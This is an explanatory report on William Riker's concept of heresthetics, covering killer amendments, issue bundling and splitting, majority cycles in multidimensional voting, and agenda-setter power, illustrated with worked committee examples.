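# Heresthetics: winning a collective choice by adding, splitting or bundling issues

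## What heresthetics is and how it differs from persuasion

Heresthetics is the American political scientist William Riker's term for winning a collective decision by changing how the choice is structured, without changing what anyone wants. Politicians practised it in legislatures and committees long before Riker named it.

Suppose a town library closes on Sundays, and its committee of five is considering a plan to open then with paid staff. Ana, Ben and Carla support the plan. Dov and Edith object to the expense and are about to lose. Dov then raises a new issue, who should do the work, and moves to amend the plan so that volunteers run the Sunday sessions. Ana gladly votes for the amendment because she has long wanted residents to help run the library. Dov and Edith vote for it too, since volunteers cost less if the library must open at all. It passes 3–2. The committee then votes on the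 amended plan. Ben thinks it wrong to give librarians' work to volunteers and would rather keep the library closed, so he joins Dov and Edith, and the plan fails 3–2.

| Member | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Open, volunteers | Open, paid staff | Closed |
| Ben | Open, paid staff | Closed | Open, volunteers |
| Carla | Open, paid staff | Open, volunteers | Closed |
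| Dov | Closed | Open, volunteers | Open, paid staff |
| Edith | Closed | Open, volunteers | Open, paid staff |

The five members ranked the options this way both before and after Dov spoke. Nobody lied, and in each vote everyone chose whichever of the two options they preferred. Three of the five still prefer the original plan to a closed library, but the committee never voted between those two.

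### The definition and the word

Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, the printed text of his 1983 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, described heresthetics as "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". By "dynamic" he meant that the list of options changes. Analysts of a vote usually start from a fixed list and work out which option wins. Riker thought that real decisions seldom have a fixed list, because people invent, reword and drop options while they are still arguing, and that someone who does this well can reach a result the original list would never have produced. His running example was the quarrel at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 over how to choose a president. Ten years later, in a passage quoted in McLean's (2002) *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)*, he compared all the things a group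 might conceivably decide to a "misty swamp", from which politicians draw the few issues that anyone actually considers.

Drew, Endo and Noguchi, in *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, trace the word to the Greek *haireomai*, "to choose", which is also the root of "heresy". They think the connection fits because a heresthetician splits a previously united group into sects. Riker used both "heresthetic" and "heresthetics". Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, in their memoir *William Harrison Riker*, say he coined the term in his 1984 article, but in that article Riker cites a 1983 essay in which he had already used it.

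### Heresthetics and rhetoric

Riker contrasted heresthetics with rhetoric, a word he used in the address to mean converting people by argument. Heresthetics means "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly". Dov could have tried to persuade Carla that Sunday opening would ruin the library's budget. If he had succeeded, "closed" would have moved to the top of her row in the table. The two methods can therefore be told apart by comparing how each person ranks the complete outcomes before and after. If the rankings have changed, someone has been persuaded. If the result has changed but the rankings haven't, the cause is how the choice was set up.

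"Willingly" may seem an odd word for Ben, who wanted Sunday opening and ended up voting it down. Riker's later definition was harsher. In his last book, *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996), he wrote that people who do not wish to serve the heresthetician's purpose are "compelled by the structure of the situation" to support it (quoted in Körösényi, *Stuck in Escher's staircase*). Both descriptions fit Ben. He voted freely between the two options he had, but he had already lost the vote on the amendment and could no longer choose between paid staff and a closed library, as he wanted. Neither definition requires deceit, although Riker knew that practitioners sometimes use it. Drew and colleagues write that heresthetic concerns rational choice, not moral choice.

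It is less clear whether heresthetics and persuasion can be separated in real politics. Körösényi argues that heresthetics does change preferences, because a new standard of judgement alters which considerations people have in mind and how much weight they give each one. One of Riker's favourite examples gives this argument some support. Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop a shipment of nerve gas through Washington, his home state. Local safety would have won him few allies, so he argued that the President had bypassed the Senate's right to give its consent, and the Senate backed him. The senators he won over may have kept their old preferences or acquired new ones. Other scholars, including Gerry Mackie, hold that such moves change only the context of a decision. Körösényi replies that nobody has political preferences apart from a context. Drew and colleagues take a middle position, arguing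 that skilled herestheticians bring latent preferences to mind but do not create new ones.

The objection applies when voters had never connected the new issue with the decision, because they then had no earlier ranking that could stay unchanged. It does not apply to the library committee, whose members all had a view about volunteers before Dov mentioned them. Historians rarely have a record of how each legislator ranked every outcome beforehand, so in many famous cases whoever tells the story is assuming that preferences stayed fixed.

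### The vocabulary of voting

An *issue dimension* is one standard by which people judge the options. The committee began with one dimension, how long to open on Sundays, and Dov's amendment added a second, how much of the work to give to volunteers. A voter's *ideal point* is the position on these dimensions that the voter likes best. Ana's might be six hours with volunteers doing all the work, and Ben's and Carla's might be six hours with volunteers doing none of it. Ben and Carla share an ideal point but still disagree, because Ben cares more about who does the work and Carla cares more about opening at all. The *status quo* is what stays in force if no proposal passes, which here means the library stays closed on Sundays.

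A *two-way majority vote* is a vote between two options, and the one with more votes wins. Parliaments often hold a series of these votes. *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (Nurmi, 1983) describes the common "amendment procedure", in which members vote first between a motion and a proposed amendment, then between the winner and the next amendment, and finally between the last winner and the status quo. With n options this takes n − 1 votes, while comparing every pair would take n(n − 1)/2. The library committee had three options, so it held two of the three possible votes, and the original plan would have won the one it skipped. Nurmi adds that the procedure favours the status quo, which only has to win the final vote.

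Dov's motion was a *killer amendment*, one whose adoption defeats a bill that had majority support without it. The *agenda setter* decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order. On a committee this is usually the chair, who could have ruled Dov's motion out of order and saved the plan.

Ana could have saved it too. She cast a *sincere vote*, which is a vote for the option one prefers of the two on the floor. A *sophisticated vote* is chosen for the final outcome it leads to. If Ana had foreseen that Ben would desert the amended plan, she would have voted against the amendment she liked. The amendment would have failed 3–2, and the original plan, her second choice, would then have beaten the status quo 3–2. But she would have needed to know how Ben ranked all three options, and voters often don't know this about one another.

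### Three moves

Körösényi finds five kinds of technique in Riker's work, while Drew and colleagues report three broad categories: control of the agenda, voting, and control of dimensions. Adding, splitting and bundling issues all change what a vote is about, and the record of these three moves is the most worth examining.

Dov *added an issue dimension*. According to Drew and colleagues, the political scientist Jack Nagel judged this to be Riker's preferred device and the one that politicians in Riker's stories attempt most often. Nurmi distinguishes it from a similar strategy, in which the losing side looks for a new option that beats the current winner by the standards people already apply. Adding a dimension means looking for a new standard, which may defeat even an option that nothing could beat by the old ones. Riker conceded that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and Dov's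 amendment was a new option that also introduced a new standard.

*Bundling* puts several issues into one proposal, which voters must accept or reject whole. Suppose two members of the committee badly want a children's room and mildly resent the cost of a music archive, two others feel the reverse, and the fifth wants neither. Each project loses 3–2 by itself. A single motion for both passes 4–1, because each of the four would rather pay for the other pair's project than go without their own. Legislators call this kind of bargain log-rolling, and Körösényi describes it as a way for passionate minorities to defeat a majority.

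*Splitting* a proposal is the reverse of bundling. If the fifth member can insist on separate votes for the children's room and the archive, both fail, even though no member's preferences have changed. Splitting can also save a popular clause that would otherwise fail because it is tied to an unpopular one. Splitting a proposal is different from splitting a majority, which is the purpose of many heresthetic moves, including Dov's.

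Riker also counted as heresthetics two practices that leave the options as they are. One is fixing the order of votes, which requires control of the procedure but no new issue. If the chair had first put volunteer-run opening against a closed library, and then put the winner against opening with paid staff, the paid-staff plan would have won, because the three options form a majority cycle in which each loses to one of the others. The other practice is strategic voting, or the sophisticated voting that Ana neglected, in which a voter changes only his or her own ballot. Both practices affect how well the three moves work. A friendly agenda setter can put a damaging amendment to the vote at the right moment, and voters who foresee its effect can vote against it.

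### Riker and the losers

Riker (1920–1993) spent most of his career at the University of Rochester, where he brought game theory and the mathematics of voting into political science and built a department around them. He was at first optimistic about prediction, and in 1961 he suggested that legislative strategy might turn out to be "a science with quite coherent rules" (quoted by McLean). By 1980, as Damiani (2026) recounts in *Looking for a Science of Politics*, he had come to believe that politics mostly lacks equilibria, meaning outcomes that no majority would overturn, and that results therefore depend on how people pose the questions. If almost any result can be overturned, the people it hurts have the most reason to overturn it. Nurmi explains that Riker thought political defeat worse than a bad bargain in a market, because the loser must live under the winning policy and cannot simply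 decline to buy. In 1983 Riker wrote, "The dynamics of politics is in the hands of the losers", a line that *The “Surprised Loser” in U.S. Presidential Elections (1952-2012)* credits with turning scholars' attention to the defeated. He argued in his presidential address that invention comes from wanting to win while expecting to lose, and that politics is full of people who want to win because those who don't tend to drop out. Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, extends the idea to parties, arguing that politicians out of office give political life a rhythm that observers miss when they watch only those in power. A side that is ahead has the opposite interest. Riker advised it to "fix" the dimensions, and Drew and colleagues suggest that it can do so by dismissing the new issue as a ploy, refusing to discuss it, or hurrying the decision.

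None of this establishes that losers succeed often. Nurmi pointed out early that showing a manoeuvre is possible does not show that it generally happens. He also noticed that policy usually changes when rulers do, so an admirer of Riker can always find a "new issue" afterwards and credit it with the result. Other scholars contest the facts in some of Riker's histories. Epstein and Shvetsova (2002), in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court*, consider whether his stories can found a new theory of politics or are the "idiosyncratic" work of one gifted man. This report next covers the evidence on that question from theory, historical cases, counts of recorded votes, laboratory experiments and studies of AI systems, in that order.

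## Theory: why a second issue can undo a majority

Majority voting usually has a stable winner when people judge the options by a single standard, and a loser then gains nothing by proposing more options of the same kind. When people apply two or more standards, a stable winner almost never exists. This difference is the theoretical basis for heresthetics, and an example with three legislators is enough to show it.

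### One issue: the median voter theorem

Suppose three legislators are deciding how much to spend on roads. Farah's ideal point is 2 million, Gil's is 5 million and Hana's is 8 million, and each prefers whichever of two sums is closer to their ideal. Any sum above 5 million loses to 5 million, because Farah and Gil vote for the smaller amount. Any sum below 5 million also loses to it, because Gil and Hana vote for the larger amount. Gil's 5 million is therefore a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes.

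The economist Duncan Black published the general result, the *median voter theorem*, in 1948. He assumed that the options lie along a line and that every voter has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each voter has one ideal point and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the ideal point of the median voter (the one in the middle) beats every other option.

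Farah can't change this result by proposing a different amount. Proposals of 3, 4 or 4.9 million all lose to 5 million. Pretending to want no roads at all wouldn't help her either, because Gil would still be in the middle. To defeat the 5 million plan, she has to get her colleagues to consider something besides the total.

### Two issues: every plan has a majority against it

Someone now asks how much of the work should go to local firms. The current plan reserves two tenths of the contracts for them, which nobody had discussed. We can now describe each plan with two numbers, spending in millions and the local share in tenths, so the current plan is (5,2). This is also Gil's ideal point. Farah's is (2,8) and Hana's is (8,8).

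Assume that a million matters as much to each legislator as a tenth of the contracts, so that each prefers the plan nearer in a straight line to their own ideal point. Farah's distance from (5,2) is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7. The other distances follow in the same way.

| Plan | Farah (2,8) | Gil (5,2) | Hana (8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |
| (5,8) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| (3.5,6) | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
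| (6,5) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Farah wanted to spend less and Hana wanted to spend more, and both lost that argument, but they agree about local firms. Hana proposes (5,8), which leaves spending unchanged, and she and Farah outvote Gil. Gil replies with (3.5,6), which gives Farah a cheaper programme in return for a smaller local share, and the two of them outvote Hana. Hana then proposes (6,5), which is closer to what Gil wants on contracts and to what she wants on spending, and she and Gil outvote Farah. But Farah and Hana both prefer (5,8) to (6,5), so if either of them proposes (5,8) again, it wins, and the group is back where it was three votes earlier.

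The plans (5,8), (3.5,6) and (6,5) form a majority cycle, often called a Condorcet cycle. The cycle arises even though each legislator ranks the three plans consistently, because a different pair of legislators makes up the majority in each vote.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains that having more than one dimension lets voters trade. With one dimension, whatever one voter gains from a change, another loses. With two, a pair of voters can each give way on the issue they care less about and gain on the other, so some pair can nearly always make a deal that both prefer to the current plan. Measuring distance differently does not remove the problem. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024), in *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, constructed an example with three voters and three candidates in which majority preferences form a cycle whether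 the voters add up their distances on the two issues, use only the larger distance, or measure in a straight line.

### How far a chain of votes can lead

A second issue need not produce a cycle. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a plan is unbeaten. If an odd number of voters judge plans by distance and have different ideal points, the plan must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, give an equivalent geometric test. A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and a plan is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. The three sides of the triangle joining Farah, Gil and Hana are all median lines, but no point lies on all three, so every plan can be beaten.

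Plott's condition is very fragile. If Gil's ideal point were (5,8), he would stand exactly between Farah and Hana, and (5,8) would beat every other plan. If his ideal point then moved by a hundredth of the contracts, to (5,7.9), no unbeaten plan would exist. Ingham reports the general version: whenever a Condorcet winner exists in several dimensions, some arbitrarily small change in preferences will leave no winner. Large electorates must meet the condition too. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended it to a continuous spread of voters, where as many people must want to move in any given range of directions as in the range directly opposite.

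The political scientist Richard McKelvey then showed how much of the space a cycle can cover. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he proved that if voters judge plans by distance and no plan is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes connects any plan to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he replaced the distance assumption with two broader conditions. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in a plan make only tiny differences to how much people like it, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. A chain then links almost any two points, apart from some extremely restrictive special cases.

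The chain can even end at a plan that everybody likes less than the one they started with. From (5,8), the legislators move to (3.5,6) and then to (6,5), as before. Suppose the next proposal is (5,9). Farah is 3.2 away from it and 5.0 from (6,5), while Hana is 3.2 away from it and 3.6 from (6,5), so they both vote for it and it passes. Yet all three legislators prefer (5,8) to (5,9), even though a majority preferred each new plan to the one before it.

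From 1978 onwards, Norman Schofield obtained related results for smooth preferences and gradual paths, in which policy moves by small steps rather than jumps. The number of issues matters more under this restriction. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that two dimensions are enough to leave almost every group with an odd number of voters without an unbeaten policy, while an even number of voters needs three. Cycles fill the space only when there is one more dimension than that, and gradual majority votes can lead from any policy to any other only when there are two more. Adding a single issue can therefore unsettle a majority without making every policy reachable by small steps.

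### What the theorems do not say about real bodies

These results concern which plans a majority would prefer to which others. They don't predict that a legislature will actually move from plan to plan, although journalists and theorists have summarised them as "anything can happen". Ingham separates two meanings of "cycle" that writers often confuse. In a static cycle, one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. In a dynamic cycle, a group adopts A, then B, then C, and then A again. Farah, Gil and Hana have a static cycle even if they vote only once.

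Majority votes can lead from one plan to a distant one only if somebody proposes the right plans in the right order. As Feld and colleagues point out, McKelvey's chain assumes that this person knows everyone's preferences, that people will vote for a plan they like only very slightly better, and that they vote sincerely each time. It also assumes that the status quo enters the voting first and that the proposer can make as many proposals as they like, however different. Under the amendment procedure common in parliaments, the status quo enters last, so the final plan must be one that a majority prefers to the status quo, and (5,9) could never replace (5,8).

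Stability depends on more than whether an unbeaten option exists. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe four voters and five options, where an option needs three votes to replace another. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth ties with each of them, so it can neither be beaten nor beat anything. The group will stay with it if it is the status quo but will never reach it from another option. Fiorina and Shepsle conclude that theorists have exaggerated the difference between having an equilibrium and lacking one, and that the surrounding rules deserve as much attention as preferences.

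Evidence from real decisions also suggests that the "anything can happen" reading is incomplete. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, write that studies of many kinds of real collective decisions find cyclical majorities very rarely, although some may escape notice. McKelvey's conclusion still follows from his assumptions, so the rarity of observed cycles means that real groups often don't meet those assumptions, or that their rules and habits stop them from acting on the cycles they have.

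### The cycle as a killer amendment

A loser who likes the status quo can keep it with only a few votes. Dov did this on the library committee with three options and two votes, and the three plans in the legislators' cycle allow the same move. Suppose (5,8) is the status quo, (3.5,6) is a bill, and (6,5) is the amended bill. The distances in the table give these rankings.

| Legislator | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
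|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
| Gil | Amended bill | Bill | Status quo |
| Hana | Status quo | Amended bill | Bill |

Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, use the same set of rankings to explain how a killer amendment works. They list three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The bill would beat the status quo. Here Farah and Gil support it.
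- The amended bill would beat the original bill. Here Gil and Hana prefer it.
- The status quo would beat the amended bill. Here Farah and Hana prefer it.

For an amendment to kill a bill, a majority must prefer the original bill to the status quo, or the bill would have failed anyway. A majority must also prefer the amended bill to the original, or the amendment fails. Finally, a majority must prefer the status quo to the amended bill, or the amended bill passes. Together, these three preferences form a majority cycle. Black's theorem rules out such a cycle on a single issue with single-peaked preferences, so someone hoping to kill a popular bill needs a second issue.

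Hana moves the amendment. If everyone votes sincerely, she and Gil pass it, she and Farah then reject the amended bill, and Hana keeps the status quo. Gil has helped produce the outcome he likes least. Like Ana, he can prevent this with one sophisticated vote, against the amendment he prefers. He and Farah can then pass the original bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins stress that the second condition therefore concerns behaviour as well as preferences, because a majority may prefer the amended bill and still refuse to vote for the amendment.

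The rule about single issues has an exception, which relies on sophisticated voting instead of being defeated by it. Suppose spending is again the only issue, with ideal points of 2, 5 and 8, and a bill would raise it from the status quo of 3 to 5. Hana proposes to amend the bill to 8 and votes for her amendment sincerely. Farah strongly opposes spending 8, but she votes for the amendment too because she knows that Gil prefers 3 to 8. The amendment passes, and Farah and Gil then defeat the amended bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal looked for this pattern of the two ends combining against the middle and found little systematic evidence that it happens often.

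A killer amendment might succeed, even though one careful vote can stop it, because a legislator like Ana doesn't know how a colleague ranks the options. Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that such ignorance lasts long in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues share this information. They think pressure from constituents, which Gil faces, is a more important reason. If the amendment concerns something his constituents care about deeply, he may be unable to explain to them why he voted against it, even though his vote would have saved a bill they also wanted. The best second issue for a heresthetician is therefore one on which some of the bill's supporters would struggle to defend a vote against the amendment to their constituents.

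Proven cases are hard to find because, once an amendment passes, the original bill is usually never put to a vote against the status quo, so historians can't observe whether it would have won. They have to infer the first of the three conditions from other evidence, and much of the dispute over Riker's examples is about that inference.

### Limits on what majorities will accept

The proof that a chain of votes can reach almost any plan leaves open how long the chain must be. Feld and colleagues measure this with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. The centre of the yolk is roughly the middle of the group, and its radius measures how far the group is from satisfying Plott's condition. The radius is zero when an unbeaten plan exists. For Farah, Gil and Hana, the centre is about (5, 6.15) and the radius about 1.85. The three plans in their cycle all lie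 within 1.9 of that centre, so the cycle stays around the middle of the group.

Feld and colleagues proved that a plan always beats any other plan that lies more than two radii further from the centre. Each vote can therefore move the group outward by at most two radii. If Gil's ideal point is (5,7.9), so that Plott's condition only just fails, the radius is about 0.05. McKelvey's theorem still applies, so some chain of votes reaches every plan, but moving outward by one unit takes at least ten votes. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes. If a rule or custom also prevents large jumps, moving outward becomes harder with every step. In one example, with a radius of 1 and no step longer than 6, a group 30 units from the centre can move only about 0.2 units further out in one vote.

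A related limit is the *uncovered set*, which contains every plan that no other plan covers. One plan *covers* another if it beats that plan, beats everything that plan beats, and at least ties with everything that plan ties with. For example, (5,8) covers (5,9). All three legislators prefer (5,8), so any majority that prefers some other plan to (5,8) also prefers that plan to (5,9). For any rival, a plan in the uncovered set beats either that rival or a third plan that beats that rival. McKelvey later showed that several kinds of political competition lead to outcomes in the uncovered set, and no plan in it lies more than four yolk radii from the centre of the yolk.

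How much this restrains a heresthetician depends on the group. For Farah, Gil and Hana, four radii is about 7.4, which excludes almost nothing on a ten-point scale. With Gil at (5,7.9), four radii is about 0.2. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups with more than a few members. Hu and Bailey (2024) cite a proof by Tovey that the radius tends towards zero as the number of voters grows, under certain assumptions about how their views are distributed. They add that many models of voting concern small committees, where the proof doesn't guarantee a small radius. A new issue should therefore be most dangerous in a small body whose members disagree about it in a lopsided way.

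Even when majority preferences form a cycle, some options can be better supported than others. Lassota and colleagues report a recent result that in any election, however many candidates there are, one can pick a shortlist of at most five so that, for each candidate left out, more than half of the voters prefer someone on the list to that candidate.

### Committees and voting on one issue at a time

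Rules can make outcomes stable even when preferences alone would not. McKelvey's chain depends on plans that change several issues at once. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a legislature that must decide one dimension at a time. Many legislatures come close to this by giving each committee its own subject and forbidding amendments outside it.

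Suppose our three legislators adopt such a rule. On contracts, their ideal points are 8, 2 and 8, so the median is 8. Farah and Hana therefore move the plan from (5,2) to (5,8). On spending, the median is still 5. Nobody can now win a vote to change either number alone. The plan (3.5,6) would still beat (5,8) in a direct vote, but it changes both numbers, so the chair rules it out of order. Shepsle called such an outcome a *structure-induced equilibrium*. It is stable under the rules, although a majority would replace it if the rules allowed.

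The example is simple because the legislators have separable preferences, meaning that what each wants on spending doesn't depend on the share that goes to local firms. If Gil wanted to spend more only when local firms got less, he would have to guess the result on contracts before deciding how to vote on spending.

Issue-by-issue voting stops the cycle, but Gil still lost his original plan, (5,2), in a vote on the new issue of contracts alone. Shepsle's rules protect a settlement from package deals but not from new issues. To keep (5,2), Gil would have needed to keep contracts off the floor, for instance by controlling a committee that could refuse to report any change.

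Losers can challenge the rules themselves. Fiorina and Shepsle list what losers can do when an outcome looks secure: invent new alternatives, change the standards by which people judge the old ones, change the voting rules, or take the matter to a different body. The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), writes that Riker's followers at Rochester mainly study institutions and believe that institutions develop to bring order to what would otherwise be chaos. On that view, heresthetics means finding a way round those institutions.

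### Does a majority vote express the popular will?

Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), arguing that if voting results depend on how the choice is set up, they can't be said to reveal what the people want. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he used "populism" to mean the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. In a passage that Ingham quotes, Riker wrote that this belief fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

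Dowding divides Riker's argument into two steps. The first begins with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required a rule to accept any set of individual rankings, to respect unanimous preferences, and to compare two options only by how people rank those two. Every rule that meets these requirements makes one person a dictator. Riker inferred that no voting method is uniquely correct, and since different methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, the result depends as much on the method as on the voters. In the second step, he argued that even if a society agrees on a method, somebody may have manipulated the agenda or voted strategically, and outsiders usually can't tell.

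Riker still favoured democracy, on the more modest ground that elections let voters remove officials who oppress them or govern badly, and that the fear of removal restrains those in power. Critics have objected that if election results are arbitrary, a politician has no reason to behave well. Dowding defends Riker by arguing that "arbitrary" does not mean random, and that politicians have a reason to behave well as long as voters are somewhat more likely to throw out a bad official than a good one.

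The political scientist Gerry Mackie wrote the longest attack on Riker's view, *Democracy Defended* (2003), and says the view had "approached the status of orthodoxy" among students of democracy. Mackie argues that cycles are rare in practice, that Riker misread the historical cases he relied on, and that a reasonable voting rule need not meet Arrow's requirement about comparing two options in isolation. He also finds a plain error of logic, which Dowding illustrates by pointing out that being unsure what your wife just said does not mean you can never be sure what she has said. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly complains in Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* that Riker mostly restates the obvious point that manipulation is logically possible.

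The logical objection is strong against Riker's claim that *all* outcomes are meaningless. If voters are choosing a single tax rate and their preferences are single-peaked, the median rate can reasonably be called what the majority wants. Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare is weaker. Ingham points out that some of it comes from laboratory committees that settled on stable decisions even though the experimenters had deliberately given them preferences with no Condorcet winner. This shows that static cycles need not become dynamic ones, but it doesn't show that static cycles are rare. Where a static cycle exists, some majority would have preferred a different decision whatever the group decided, so part of Riker's argument survives. Ingham thinks this part counts against Riker's own ideal, because a government that is supposed to respond to the majority has no clear instruction to follow.

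Other critics accept the cycles but deny that they are a defect. Iain McLean's review *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009) calls Mackie an enemy of Riker and Anthony McGann "a mere acquaintance". McGann argues that letting majorities overturn one another protects minorities better than requiring larger majorities. He imagines eight voters in camps of three, three and two, at the corners of a triangle. If a decision needs five votes, any two camps can win together, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. If it needs six, only the two larger camps can win together, and the smallest loses all its influence. If it needs seven, nobody can change a status quo inside the triangle, however unfair it is to one camp.

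Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, had already noticed that pluralists and social choice theorists were using the word "stability" in opposite ways. Pluralists believe that democracy is safest when people belong to many overlapping groups and no single majority always wins. They regarded such divisions as a source of stability, while social choice theorists saw the same patterns of preference as the cause of unstable voting. In Miller's view, the losers in a cycle have a reason to keep taking part because they may win next time. Farah, Gil and Hana each lose one of the three votes in their cycle and win the other two. If Farah and Hana had identical ideal points, the cycle would disappear, and Gil would lose every vote on which he disagreed with them.

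This protection depends on the losers being able to make the next proposal. If Hana alone decides what comes to a vote, she can stop after the first vote, which leaves the outcome at (5,8). Gil and Farah both prefer (3.5,6), but they never get to vote on it.

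## Theory: what an agenda setter gains when voters look ahead

An agenda setter who can stop the voting whenever she likes has a large advantage over her colleagues. Their obvious defence is to look ahead and reject any proposal that leads to an outcome they dislike. More recent work shows that this defence can fail completely if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote and everyone knows when the voting will end. From the early 1980s, many theorists had thought the defence worked well.

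### An agenda fixed in advance

McKelvey's chains of votes depend on sincere voting. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) asked what majorities do when everyone votes strategically, and concluded that the way a body builds its agenda limits the results it can reach. The *default* is the option that stands until a proposal beats it. Their main result, published in a journal in 1984, is that an agenda setter facing sophisticated voters can obtain only options that the original default does not cover.

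Shepsle and Weingast's setter writes out the whole list of proposals before anyone votes, as setters did in most models of the time. Voters can then look ahead easily by starting from the last item and working backwards. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, point out that fixing the list prevents the setter from adjusting her next proposal to the result of the previous vote, but lets her commit to proposals that she would not want to make when the time came.

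They illustrate this with four options, a setter who has no vote, and three voters. The default is z.

| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Only y beats z, but x beats y and w beats x. If everyone votes sincerely, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes 2–1. She ends up with w, her favourite option, although all three voters prefer z.

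She can't get that far when sophisticated voters face a fixed list. Her best strategy is to announce that she will propose x and then y. If x passes, it will also beat y, but if x fails, y will beat z. The vote on x is therefore a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x. No fixed list can give her w because z covers w, meaning that z beats w and so does y, the only option that beats z.

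*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argued that this reassuring conclusion depended on one type of agenda, the amendment agenda. Congress and other bodies often use other types, and when a model permits everything common parliamentary practice does, the setter has more influence, even when voters are strategic.

### Choosing each proposal as the voting proceeds

Ali and colleagues dropped the fixed list. In their model, one setter faces an odd number of voters for a known number of rounds. In each round she proposes an option, and the voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the next default, and only the last winner takes effect. The setter and the voters look ahead, and nobody can make a binding promise about later rounds. Ali and colleagues call this *real-time agenda control*.

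Suppose there are three rounds and the default is again z. The way to find the result is to begin with the last round.

No vote follows round 3, so everyone votes sincerely in that round. The setter proposes her favourite among the options that beat the default. A default of z therefore leads to y, a default of y leads to x, and a default of x leads to w.

**In round 2**, if the default is still z, the setter proposes y. Passing it leads to x in round 3, and rejecting it leads to y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so y passes and the outcome is x. If the default is y, she proposes x. Passing it leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so x passes and the outcome is w.

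In round 1, the default is z and the setter proposes y. The final result will be w if y passes and x if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass y. They then pass x in round 2 and w in round 3.

The setter makes the same three proposals that would have worked on sincere voters and gets the same result, but the votes are different. In round 1, voter 1 votes for y, his least favourite option, over z, his favourite, because he can see that z won't survive. The setter could also propose w at once. Voters 1 and 3 would pass it, although both prefer the default, because rejecting it would lead to x.

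Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to w, and they could keep z by rejecting every proposal. But voter 3 likes y even more than z, and would join voter 2 to pass it in the last round. Voter 1, who likes y least, therefore can't rely on voter 3 to keep rejecting proposals. A binding pact would solve this problem, and Ali and colleagues leave open how far such voting blocs would reduce the setter's power.

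Ali and colleagues argue that their model can also describe a parliament in which the status quo enters the voting last. Each round can stand for a whole bill, since a legislature can replace a law before the date it concerns. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, for instance, were due to expire in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before they expired. Ali and colleagues also prove that the result is the same under several other procedures, including one in which passing a proposal ends the debate.

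### The condition for complete control

The four-option example works because, for every default except w, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if this holds for every option except the setter's favourite.

Their main theorem covers a finite list of options that everyone ranks without ties. If the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one (three rounds for four options, for example), the setter is certain to get her favourite from every possible default if and only if the decision is manipulable. For continuous choices, such as sums of money, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes if there are enough rounds and voters always break the same tie the same way.

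A single sticking point can stop the setter. In a second example, Ali and colleagues change the majorities so that x beats both w and z. If z is still the default in the last round, the setter will propose x, and it will pass. The voters know this, so they reject anything she likes better than x in earlier rounds, however many rounds there are. She would do better with a fixed list of w followed by y, because a majority would accept w to avoid ending with y. Without the list, the voters have no reason to fear y, because they know that if w failed she would rather propose x.

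A Condorcet winner is always a sticking point unless the setter likes it best, so she has the same reason as any other heresthetician to prefer decisions without one. With a short list of options, manipulability holds for some sets of preferences and fails for others. When people judge plans by distance from their ideal on several issues, manipulability depends mostly on the number of issues.

### Why the setter wants a third issue

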